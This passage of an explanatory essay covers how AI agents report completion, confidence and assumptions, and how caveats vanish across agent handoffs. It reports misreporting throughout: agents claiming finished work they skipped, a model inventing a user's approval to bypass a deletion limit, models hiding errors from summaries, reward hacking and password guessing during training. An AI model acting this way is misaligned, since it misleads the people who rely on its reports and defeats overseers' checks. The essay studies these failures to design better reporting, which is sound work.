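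In three of four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may recognise a gap mainly when it is severe, which would make those questions harder to answer well in any case. Flags are also meant to help the reader correct the agent, but the test scored only the first answer, so nobody had the chance to do so.

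Huang and colleagues tested agents on 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs. They made the goal, context or constraints vague or left them out, then ran every version with five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the results when information was missing.

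| Missing from the task | Finished the task, % | Kept to the constraints, % | Did both, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

When the goal was missing, most runs ended without a finished result, which at least alerts the user. When the restrictions were missing, agents finished as often as with full instructions, and every finished run violated at least one restriction. This is partly because the test judged agents by restrictions nobody had told them about. But when the restrictions were vague rather than missing, agents still violated them in more than half of runs.

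Agents seldom asked about such restrictions. The published estimates imply that they asked a question in at least 24% of runs with a missing goal, but in no more than about 10% of runs with missing constraints. A missing goal can stop an agent from working, but an agent can carry on without knowing about a restriction. So assumptions about permission probably need flags more than any other kind, and users can't count on agents to raise them.

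How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Across all the incomplete tasks, the average was 26.6% in the NullClaw harness and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three. Training can also raise the rate. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that learned when to ask for clarification. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions in one test set, and it correctly decided whether to ask for 84% of vague and complete instructions combined. The second figure is needed because an agent that questioned every instruction would score 100% on the first.

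Agents can also fail to state assumptions that their method depends on, as distinct from assumptions about the request. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), language models had to write programs that predict risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment, using only past cases that had received no intervention. This gives the intended prediction only under certain conditions, such as that cases with and without an intervention are comparable once the program accounts for recorded differences. Among responses that otherwise used a suitable method, the initial set of models named at least one such assumption in 13 of 534 (2.4%), and a set of frontier models did so in 95 of 450 (21.1%). Opus 5.5 named one in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, compared with 25 of 120 for the other frontier models, so the omission is not an inherent limit of language models.

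### Which assumptions to leave out

No agent could flag everything it assumes. Even the email rests on the assumptions that the customer reads English, that the order database is not corrupt and that the person who assigned the task works for the company. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people making requests often leave out what seems obvious.

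Checking one assumption still leaves others unconfirmed. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which examines ways of verifying language models' reasoning, argues that every such method checks some things and assumes others. A proof checker can confirm each step of a proof, but it takes the statement of the theorem as given, and a language model may have written that statement incorrectly. The agent's lookup of the cancelled order likewise depends on the order database being right.

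An agent should therefore flag an assumption only if the recipient would act differently on learning that it was false, and only if it is likely enough to be false to justify reading about it. A corrupt database would certainly change what the recipient does, but if the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss on $40 is a small fraction of a cent. If the email greets the customer by a nickname from the old record, the agent could easily be wrong, but the recipient would do nothing about it. The old address meets both conditions. Leaving out the other two also makes the recipient more likely to read the flag about the address, since readers who see too many warnings start to skip them.

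This rule can't help with assumptions the agent doesn't notice, and in most of Wen and colleagues' runs the agents showed no sign of noticing any. A company can rely less on the agent by listing the assumptions that most often prove wrong for each kind of action. For an email, it could require the agent to report where it found the address and the date of that record. A program could then raise the flag whenever the record was more than a year old, even if the agent hadn't questioned it.

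A list like this covers only the assumptions that somebody foresaw. Few people would have thought to list the assumption that another confirmation page will follow, but a broader rule to treat every submit button on a live website as final would have covered it.

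## How people and programs use scores, labels and flags

A score, label or flag is useful only if it changes what the recipient does. In the invented order example, the recipient should look up the refund, compare the email address with the current record and leave the cancellation alone. In experiments, signs of uncertainty change what people believe but often don't improve their decisions. A program can follow an exact rule for when to check, but it loses money if the scores are inflated. Another language model may pass the claim on without its label.

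### Judging an answer by how it sounds

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its wording. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer, but didn't show it to participants.

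People who read ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

A second experiment varied the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure") and the length of the explanation, and both affected people's estimates. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

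Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better. But participants were no more accurate when they had to answer the exam questions themselves. Few had any relevant expertise. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one. The recipient of the order report can do so by checking the payment system for the refund.

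A detailed report can also mislead somebody who checks it. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes an agent that moved bookmarks from a folder of notes into one table and deleted the old files. The user found the agent's report thorough and believed it, but still checked the number of deletions, four of the files the agent had kept and about eight rows of the table. Everything matched. But the agent had copied only the first link from each note, and a later extraction recovered 196 missing links. Checking more rows would not have revealed the problem, because the missing links had no rows. A report that gave "every link copied" its own status would have shown that nobody had compared the table with the notes.

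### Numbers, words and colours

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of showing a chatbot's confidence to 5,151 American adults who use AI. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. Some participants saw no indicator, and the rest saw a label ("high" or "low" confidence), a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble with the same words as the label, icons for sources, or sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

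People rated answers marked as high confidence only slightly more accurate than those marked as low confidence, with averages of 3.77 and 3.62 on a five-point scale. These ratings did not differ clearly between labels, percentages, bubbles and sentences. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, though they lost more trust in the chatbot when a wrong answer had been marked as high confidence than when it had been marked as low. Participants rated an answer but had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether a low score would have prompted them to check.

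Interviews with eight people suggest that the effects were weak partly because people understood "confidence" differently. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was right or how closely it followed its source. One participant assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. In an agent's report, that participant would take a score of 0.98 to mean "completed". A status label beside the score should make this mistake less likely, but Warren and colleagues did not test the combination.

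High scores can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Adding an explanation made no difference.

More detailed scores don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions, each shown with an answer from a model that was wrong half the time. They could follow links or search the web before answering. One group saw no scores, and the other three each saw the model's uncertainty in a different form.

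| What participants saw | Agreed with the model, % | Answered correctly, % | Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 67.4 | 65.7 | 4.25 |
| A bar with one score for the whole answer | 65.7 | 61.7 | 4.09 |
| A diagram with a score for each reasoning step | 66.9 | 64.6 | 3.96 |
| Red shading on uncertain words | 73.0 | 64.8 | 4.16 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The shading made people agree with the model more often, although its purpose was to point out doubtful words. The bar and the diagram made people less sure of their own answers without improving those answers.

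People who saw the diagram also did less outside checking. They averaged 0.32 on the study's measure of link use, compared with 0.56 for people who saw no scores. For web searches, the averages were 0.25 and 0.34. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram to judge reliability and felt less need to look elsewhere. The danger for structured reports is that a neat table of scores could replace the lookup it was supposed to prompt. An entry such as "not confirmed: look up the refund by order number" at least gives the reader a next step.

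Good scores might work better than these results suggest, since the researchers did not select the model's scores for quality and models are often overconfident. Each level of detail also had its own visual design, which may explain some of the differences. More importantly, participants were judging answers to questions, not reports of actions. One study that did involve actions is *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), in which 20 computer science students used an agent that can send emails and run commands. None had used a comparable agent before, so they may behave differently from employees who read such reports every day.

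### Warnings that appear too often

Chatbots routinely carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but Villavicencio and colleagues point out that users often accept wrong answers without much thought. The same notice appears beside right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. An agent that flags every email creates the same problem.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails, 20 of them to a wrong address. A company could flag all 1,000, or only the 200 whose addresses come from records more than a year old. Those 200 include 16 of the 20 errors.

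| Policy | Flags | Flags that point to an error | Errors found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every email | 1,000 | 2% | 4 |
| Flag old records only | 200 | 8% | 16 |

The last column assumes that the reader has time to check 200 flags and picks them at random. The reader would find four times as many errors with the shorter list. If everything were flagged, the reader would find more errors only by checking well beyond the first 200 flags, and most people would stop long before then if they found nothing wrong in 98 flags out of 100.

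These figures are invented, and none of the experiments above varied how often a warning appeared, so neither can show how quickly readers of agents' reports would start ignoring flags. A company can measure this by recording how many flags people follow up and how many of those reveal an error. If people follow up fewer flags while the share that reveal errors stays the same, they are probably seeing too many. The company could also have a program compare each address with the current record and show people only the mismatches.

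### When a program can skip a check

A program can process every warning without fatigue, but it needs a rule for when to check a claim of completion. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true, *L* the loss if it is false and nobody checks it, and *c* the cost of a check. Assume for now that a check always catches a false claim in time to prevent the loss.

Skipping the check is then cheaper when

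(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c* / *L*.

If a wrong "done" costs $120 and a check costs $3, the program should skip the check only when the score is above 0.975 (1 − 3/120). At a score of 0.99, the expected loss from skipping is $1.20, which is less than the cost of the check. At 0.95, the expected loss is $6, so the program should run the check.

| Loss from a wrong "done" | Cost of a check | Skip the check above |
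|---|---|---|
| $40 | $3 | 0.925 |
| $120 | $3 | 0.975 |
| $120 | $0.10 | 0.9992 |
| $10,000 | $3 | 0.9997 |

Cheap automatic lookups are nearly always worth making, as the third row shows. When an error would be very expensive, the threshold is higher than most scores can meaningfully express. An agent that scores in steps of 0.05 can't report anything between 0.95 and 1, and a company would need thousands of past results to tell whether a score of 0.9997 was accurate, so the practical rule is to check every time.

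The threshold is lower when the check misses some false claims. If the $3 check catches only half of them, it prevents only half of the loss, so the program should skip it when the confidence score is above 0.95.

#### The cost of inflated scores

The rule works only if the scores match how often the claims are true. Suppose the agent gives a refund a score of 0.98. At that score, the expected loss from skipping the $3 check is $2.40, so the program skips it. If claims with that score are true only 90% of the time, the real expected loss is 0.10 × $120 = $12. Over 1,000 such refunds, skipping the checks saves $3,000 but loses about $12,000.

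Because agents usually overestimate their success, the company should correct the scores first, so that the program treats a score of 0.98 as 0.90 and checks the claim. A few good results are not enough to show that a group of claims is above the threshold. If only 97.5% of the claims were true, 119 in a row would still all be true almost 5% of the time. The company would therefore want to check at least 119 claims without finding an error, at a cost of $357, before it stopped checking.

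The program should also keep checking a few high-scoring claims at random. Otherwise it would check only low-scoring claims, and nobody would notice if the high scores became less accurate. Checking one in 20 costs an average of $0.15 per claim.

#### What a good score saves

Even perfectly calibrated scores save no money if every claim gets the same score. Suppose 95% of an agent's refund claims are true, and that skipping every check costs an average of $6 per claim while checking every claim costs $3. If the scores correctly divide the claims into two equal groups, one 99% true and the other 91% true, the program can check only the second group. That lowers the average cost to $2.10 per claim, 90 cents less than checking everything.

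*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that uses an uncertainty score to coordinate several agents. It concludes that the score's usefulness depends on whether it can detect the task's main kind of failure. For example, an agent that uses an outdated address may show no uncertainty.

### Using the label with the score

A program that receives both a label and a score should read the label first, because the label determines whether the score matters.

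| Label | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| Completed | Continue, unless something may have changed since the confirmation |
| Attempted and believed successful | Compare the corrected score with the threshold |
| Outcome unknown | Check, or retry with the same idempotency key |
| Failed | Retry, or hand the work to a person |
| Not attempted | Read the reason, then assign the work again or ask for permission |

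"Partly done" doesn't need its own rule, because the program can apply the table to each part.

A program can detect bad reports by comparing the score with the status label. If an agent labels a refund "outcome unknown" but scores it 0.98, at least one entry is wrong, because that label means the evidence doesn't favour either outcome. A score of 0.60 beside "completed" is just as suspicious. The program can reject either report without checking the refund itself.

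A flag identifies what to check, but not how much of the doubt the check would remove. The email in the invented order has a score of 0.70, and the old address has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the customer can receive the message only at the right address, confirming the address raises the chance of receiving it from 0.70 to 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. The lookup is still worth doing, but it doesn't justify changing the email's label to "completed".

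### Tasks with many steps

Small chances of failure add up over a long task. If ten required steps each have a 0.95 chance of success and fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the steps are not independent, the chance can range from 0.50, when no run has more than one failure, to 0.95, when all the steps succeed or fail together.

Where to check an agent's work depends on whether its steps would fail for the same reason. For example, if ten steps all rely on the same customer record, a wrong record would ruin every one of them, so checking the record early removes most of the risk. If the steps fail for unrelated reasons, no single early check will help much, and the program should check the final result.

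A program can also go wrong by applying its threshold to each step separately. Ten independent steps scored at 0.98 all pass a threshold of 0.975, but the whole task has only about a 0.82 chance of succeeding. If task failure costs $120, skipping every check loses about $22 on average. The threshold should apply to the event that causes the loss, which here is task failure. For the task to reach 0.975, each of the ten steps would need a score of about 0.9975.

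#### The weakest required step

Status labels need a different rule because a program can't multiply them. A sensible rule is that a task's status is no stronger than that of its weakest required step. The labels, from weakest to strongest, are "failed" or "not attempted", then "outcome unknown", then "attempted and believed successful", then "completed". In the invented order example, the cancellation is completed, the email is believed successful and the refund's outcome is unknown, so the whole task is "outcome unknown". A billing program that reads only this value will not close the case by mistake.

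The rule sets only an upper limit, because a long task can be less likely to have succeeded than any of its steps. Suppose every step is labelled "attempted and believed successful" and has an independent 0.95 chance of having succeeded. The chance that the whole task succeeded is about 0.51 with 13 steps and 0.49 with 14. At 14 steps, "believed successful" is no longer true of the task, even though it is true of every step. A program should therefore lower the task's label when the combined score falls below 0.5.

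In other cases the rule is too strict:

- **Optional steps:** A failed attempt to add a courtesy note to the customer's file shouldn't make the whole order "failed". Whoever assigns the task should decide which steps are required, because an agent could otherwise call any failed step optional.
- **Alternative routes:** If the agent notifies the customer by both email and text message, only one has to arrive. With independent chances of 0.70 each, at least one arrives 91% of the time. The status should come from the stronger route.
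- **Later confirmation:** An agent may be unsure whether a refund form was submitted, then find the refund in the payment system by its reference number. The confirmed result settles the matter, and the doubtful step no longer counts against the task.

### When one agent reports another's work

A label can become stronger as it passes between agents, even if nobody checks anything. Suppose a separate mail agent sends the email in the invented order, and its report passes through two more agents.

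| Who writes it | What it says | What the reader will take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | The server accepted the message; delivery not confirmed | Attempted and believed successful |
| Main agent | The customer was emailed | Probably completed |
| Case-management agent | Customer notified | Completed |

Each sentence is a natural summary of the one before, but the last is a much stronger claim than the first and contains no sign that anyone should check it.

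Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges a similar problem. Before publishing it, Anthropic asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal records. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft omitted how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study such settings, but it gave no rate for the behavior.

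Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often other models do this. They asked 14 models to summarise three documents with the help of a subagent, which returned five sentences on each document without the source text. The researchers had replaced one main claim in the subagent's summary with a false one, which the models repeated in 40.1% of cases on average. When the models answered questions about long documents from a subagent's report, they adopted the false claim 94.7% of the time.

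In one test, a reliability score barely changed how often six models adopted false content from search results, even though they were told to take the score into account. They adopted it 71.5% of the time when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. Using the words "low" and "high" instead made slightly more difference, with rates of 70.3% and 74.9%. So a company can't rely on a model to apply a threshold to a score it is shown. Ordinary code should compare the score with the threshold and, if the score is too low, block the next step until someone has checked.

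Some models' reasoning mentioned a problem that their final answers left out. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from a calculation tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of cases for one model and 96% for the other. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or calculation results included a warning to the user.

#### How the caveat disappears

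Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested whether models keep a caveat during ordinary handoffs. An agent claimed that an action was authorised but marked the claim as unverified. Small open models then summarised the message or shortened it into a note for later use. The summaries presented the claim as fact in 10–13% of cases, mostly when the smallest model wrote them. The shortened notes did so in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model.

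Losing the caveat affected what the next model did. One model approved risky actions 9% of the time when the claim was marked "unverified" and 98% of the time when that caveat was gone. Saying who made the claim worked much less well than marking it "unverified". In a related test of the same model, approval was 87% with "requester-reported" and 16% with "unverified". Similarly, "the mail agent reports that the customer was emailed" may not give the next agent enough reason to doubt the claim. Hu tested claims about permission, though, and the results may differ for claims about completed work.

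If each summary independently drops a caveat 12% of the time, the caveat survives five handoffs only 53% of the time. Later agents can't restore it from the summary, because a claim that has lost its caveat looks the same as a confirmed claim.

This can also happen with a single agent, when it summarises its earlier work to make room for more. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies summaries in which an agent states permissions or requirements that the record contradicts. In its example, an agent summarises a recorded rejection as a rule that approval is required, then continues from the summary as if it were reliable.

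#### Eight true reports and an unfinished job

Reports can also mislead as a group even when each one is true. The user whose agent deleted the 474 files had also assigned eight agents to convert different software repositories to the same file format. All eight finished and reported success, but none updated the shared document that tracked the project, because each was trying not to interfere with the others' work.

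The mistake here would be to label the whole job "completed" because eight steps were, when no agent owned the ninth required step, the tracking document. No agent overclaimed, and no label changed. The weakest-step rule catches this mistake only if the list of required steps comes from the original request, because a list assembled from the agents' reports would contain only the eight completed steps. With the list from the request, the tracking document would be labeled "not attempted", and so would the job.

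### Passing the original record along

The remedy is to keep the first agent's label, and the evidence for it, out of the summary altogether. Language models can still write the prose that people read, but ordinary software carries the record:

1. The mail agent returns a record with the exact claim, its label, its score, any flagged assumption, the time and a pointer to the evidence, such as the mail server's reply.
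2. The software saves the record and gives it an identifier. The main agent can refer to the record but can't edit it.
3. The main agent writes its summary. The software copies the original record into the final report beside it.
4. If somebody later confirms delivery, the software adds a new entry with the new evidence and time, and keeps the old one.
5. The software works out the status of the whole task from the records and the list of required steps.

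Under this arrangement, the main agent may still write that the customer was emailed. But the field beside that sentence will keep the mail agent's original value, "attempted and believed successful", and a program that reads the field will ignore the stronger wording.

Copying a claim's status has to bypass the language model. Hu tested whether a caveat survives a summary better in a structured field than in prose, and neither format was reliable with both models. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the caveat 85–88% of the time in a structured field and 20–25% of the time in prose. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it about 10% of the time in a field and every time in prose. Hu recommends attaching the status to the specific claim and carrying it separately through every handoff, but did not build a complete system to test this.

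Multi-agent systems often combine subagents' results without tracking how uncertain they are. None of the training methods covered in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explicitly models the uncertainty of subagents' claims. Two of them combine results through a language model's summary, which the survey calls "lossy and uncalibrated".

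Copied records can make a report very long. If 200 subagents each return three records, few people will read all 600. The software can show the status of the whole task and every required step that isn't "completed", and keep the rest available on request. It should choose what to show by a fixed rule, because a model asked to pick the important records could leave out the same caveats it would have dropped from a summary.

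Copying also preserves mistakes, so if the mail agent wrongly writes "completed", every later reader will see that label. But anyone who follows the pointer to the server's reply can find the error, because the reply shows only that the server accepted the message. The time on the record also shows whether a failure notice could have arrived since.

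## Whether models fill in the fields truthfully: instructions and training

A language model can fill a required field with something it made up, and software that copies the entry accurately doesn't make it true. Anthropic describes a case in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model in two configurations. A deletion could go ahead only with the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a made-up quotation from the user that began "Bypass limit for deletes please". Anthropic's monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

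Such cases support a general argument against structured reports. The same model that would have written a misleading sentence also fills in the fields. If its training rewarded reports that look successful, it will tend to choose entries that look successful, and the recipient will get the same exaggerations in a format that looks more official.

### Whether a model answers a field as it writes prose

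The argument assumes that a model that misleads in prose will also mislead in a field. This sometimes happens, as in AppWorld, where two kinds of agent wrote "success" in their status field every time. But models can also answer much better when the question is more specific.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes using agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on large tasks that were hard to check. The agents often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They listed at length what they had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out what was missing. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small project that involved reproducing a research paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so, but when he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied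 immediately that it had not.

Every report can include a required field for unfinished work. "Parts of the request not completed" is a better label for it than "Status", because an agent can't fill it in with a general impression of success.

However, a person asked Greenblatt's question after the work was over, and agents may be less frank when they fill in a form for a program. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, agents often made excuses, such as calling it a documented limitation or citing nonexistent time limits. They responded much better when a human user merely hinted that something should be done.

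A model may also report a false result even when it has the information needed for a true report. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run code. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation described an invented account of an experiment that never took place. These translations can be wrong, as Anthropic warned in its June system card, but if this one was right, the model had the information it needed to report truthfully. A "Result" field would not have helped, but a field for the test run's identifier would have had no valid entry.

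### Whether training rewards reports that look successful

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program or another model. If it can't detect that part of a task wasn't done, a model that hides the omission in its report will score at least as well as one that admits it, and often better.

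Greenblatt thinks this is the main cause of the behaviour he saw. The parts agents skipped were usually the harder ones, where they were more likely to fail and a program could not easily check the result. He guesses that training rewarded agents for leaving out work that might visibly fail and for not mentioning the omission. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes from a mixture of habits that training rewarded, rather than from a plan to sabotage anyone's work.

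His evidence is mostly his own experience on unusually difficult tasks, and he infers the cause from the behaviour. OpenAI could examine the training itself, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* describes what the company disclosed in September 2026. During reinforcement learning that ended on 30 May, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries when a task exceeded the model's memory limit, and they added instructions for the next copy. One instruction was to be transparent only if asked and to give only a link to the file in the final answer. Others were to invent missing historical data or to hide mismatches between versions of a source.

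A monitoring system found the instructions on 9 July. They appeared in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 0.27% of those by its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI believes misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training. All the cases came from models in training or testing. A required field could counter an instruction to be transparent only if asked, because the model would be asked every time, but it would not stop a model from inventing data.

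Anthropic reports lower rates of false reporting during training, but they are not comparable with OverclaimBench's rates for incomplete reviews. A classifier flagged episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. In environments shared by all the compared models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, and the percentages cover all episodes, including those where the model had nothing to conceal. The percentages also don't show whether the false reports earned a reward.

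For cheating, the company also measured how often it was rewarded. Mythos 5.1 and the most recent models it was compared with tried to get answers from outside the task's materials in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in the environments they shared. In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models, so most attempts to cheat apparently went unrewarded.

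A few badly designed tasks may still be enough to teach a habit. Some of Anthropic's computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, so they rewarded models for guessing common passwords. When Anthropic tested its models on other login screens without this fault, every model tried to guess in every attempt. Anthropic judged that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded or allowed such shortcuts, and temporarily removed them from future training. This evidence concerns actions, not reports, but a grader that mistakenly rewards a false "completed" could have the same effect.

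### An experiment on whom the model tries to please

A model that writes flattering reports may be trying to satisfy its grader, or it may have concluded that users like such reports. These motives are hard to tell apart because graders and users usually want the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) separates them by teaching a model that the grader and the user want different things.

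Their example compares two ways to write a repeated operation in a program, a for-loop and a more compact form called a list comprehension. Suppose researchers teach a model only that the grader rewards list comprehensions, and it starts to write them. It might be pursuing the reward, or it might have inferred that users want list comprehensions too. If researchers also teach it that users prefer for-loops, its choice shows whether it follows the grader's preference or the users'.

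The researchers give the model these beliefs by training it further on invented documents in which the beliefs are true. The test can then be an ordinary task that mentions neither the grader nor the conflict, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. Since the versions came from the same run, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency to please a grader. It is weaker evidence about current products, because o3 is an old model and companies add safety training before release.

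The result is also evidence against the claim that models will inevitably fill in fields to show success. A model that seeks reward will falsely write "completed" if it expects the grader to accept the word, but it will do better by reporting the timeout if it expects the grader to look up the refund. What it learns about graders therefore matters more than whether the report is in prose or a table. It may report honestly only where it expects a check, so a company should randomly select which records to check.

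### What a field makes harder to hide

A field can make a false claim explicit. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie directly, clearly and in an obviously intentional way, but they had misled him more indirectly. For example, a report might include a section on limitations but describe a skipped part of the task so vaguely that a reader would not realise it had been skipped. A field labelled "Parts of the request not completed" prevents this vagueness, because the agent must either disclose the skipped part or write "none", which is plainly false.

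Fable 5.1's invented approval shows that models will sometimes make a plainly false statement. But the model had to supply the user's words, so a program could search the user's messages and find that those words were not there. A box marked "User approved: yes" would have given the program nothing specific to look for. For a refund, the field could similarly require the payment system's reference number and the lookup that found it.

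Clearly defined labels also help in training. To penalise "All set!", a grader first has to decide what the model was claiming. "Completed" has a fixed condition, so a program can search the transcript for a lookup made after the refund request and penalise the label if there isn't one. But because any lookup satisfies the program, the penalty might teach a model to make a pointless one, perhaps of the wrong order. Greenblatt's impression is that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it. The grader should therefore sometimes check the payment record directly.

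Omissions are harder to penalise, because the report may contain no false entry. Anthropic tests for such omissions with coding tasks whose solution has been left in the files by accident, such as in an earlier version of the code. Copying the solution matters less in this test than failing to tell the user. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. Its report that the fix worked could be true, but the user would wrongly believe that the model had worked out the solution itself. The omission would show up on a form only if there were a field for where the solution came from.

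Anthropic's broader behavioural tests show a similar pattern. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed completion less often than earlier models, but it scored about the same as recent models on important omissions and on not disclosing lazy or bad behaviour. As false claims become rarer, fields for listing what is missing should become more useful relative to fields for reporting whether the agent succeeded.

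### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be transparent about what they do and do not know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example close to an assumption flag. A model helping someone compare job offers may rely on a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

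Under the document, models should also control and communicate the side effects of their actions. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that this is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. A company that needs every side effect recorded should therefore make the field compulsory in its own software rather than rely on the default.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* plays the same role for Claude. It generally ranks ethics, including honesty, above helpfulness. It also rejects help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt", so a report with a caveat on every line would also fail to meet its standard.

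The constitution mostly favours good judgment over strict rules, because rules can produce bad results in cases nobody foresaw. But it also says that clear rules make violations easier to identify and suit situations where errors would have very serious consequences. A status label is such a rule. It makes sense to fix the meaning of "completed" for refunds and let the model judge which of its minor assumptions to flag.

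Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new Model Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes instructions that OpenAI suggests developers use. Under these instructions, the model makes reasonable, reversible assumptions, keeps working and states what it assumed. It should stop to ask only if the scope of the task changes greatly, it is blocked or the user has to make a decision, and it should check in before doing anything irreversible. Developers can also give the model a tool for asking a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the order example, the agent could ask whether the customer's address is current and look up the refund while it waits.

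### What has changed models' behaviour

Anthropic has tested how models summarise a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor that went through the June 2026 system card, lists the share of dishonest summaries:

| Model, newest first | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |

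The fall from 65% to about 4% within a few releases is strong evidence that models don't inevitably make failed work look successful, but the figures don't show which change in training was responsible.

A model with a low rate on this test can still make false reports elsewhere. In OverclaimBench, the same Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete runs. One likely reason is that a failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, but nothing there marks a file as unread. To report an unread file, the model has to compare what it was asked to read with what it read. A program can make that comparison and add the unread files to the report.

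OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote far fewer summaries that hid errors than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI says its alignment improvements ranged from the data used in early training to the grading used in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These results would be expected if bad grading had been part of the problem, but OpenAI changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the grading.

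OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls these "known obstacles". An agent that knows about an obstacle only needs to write it down, so instructions might fix this problem.

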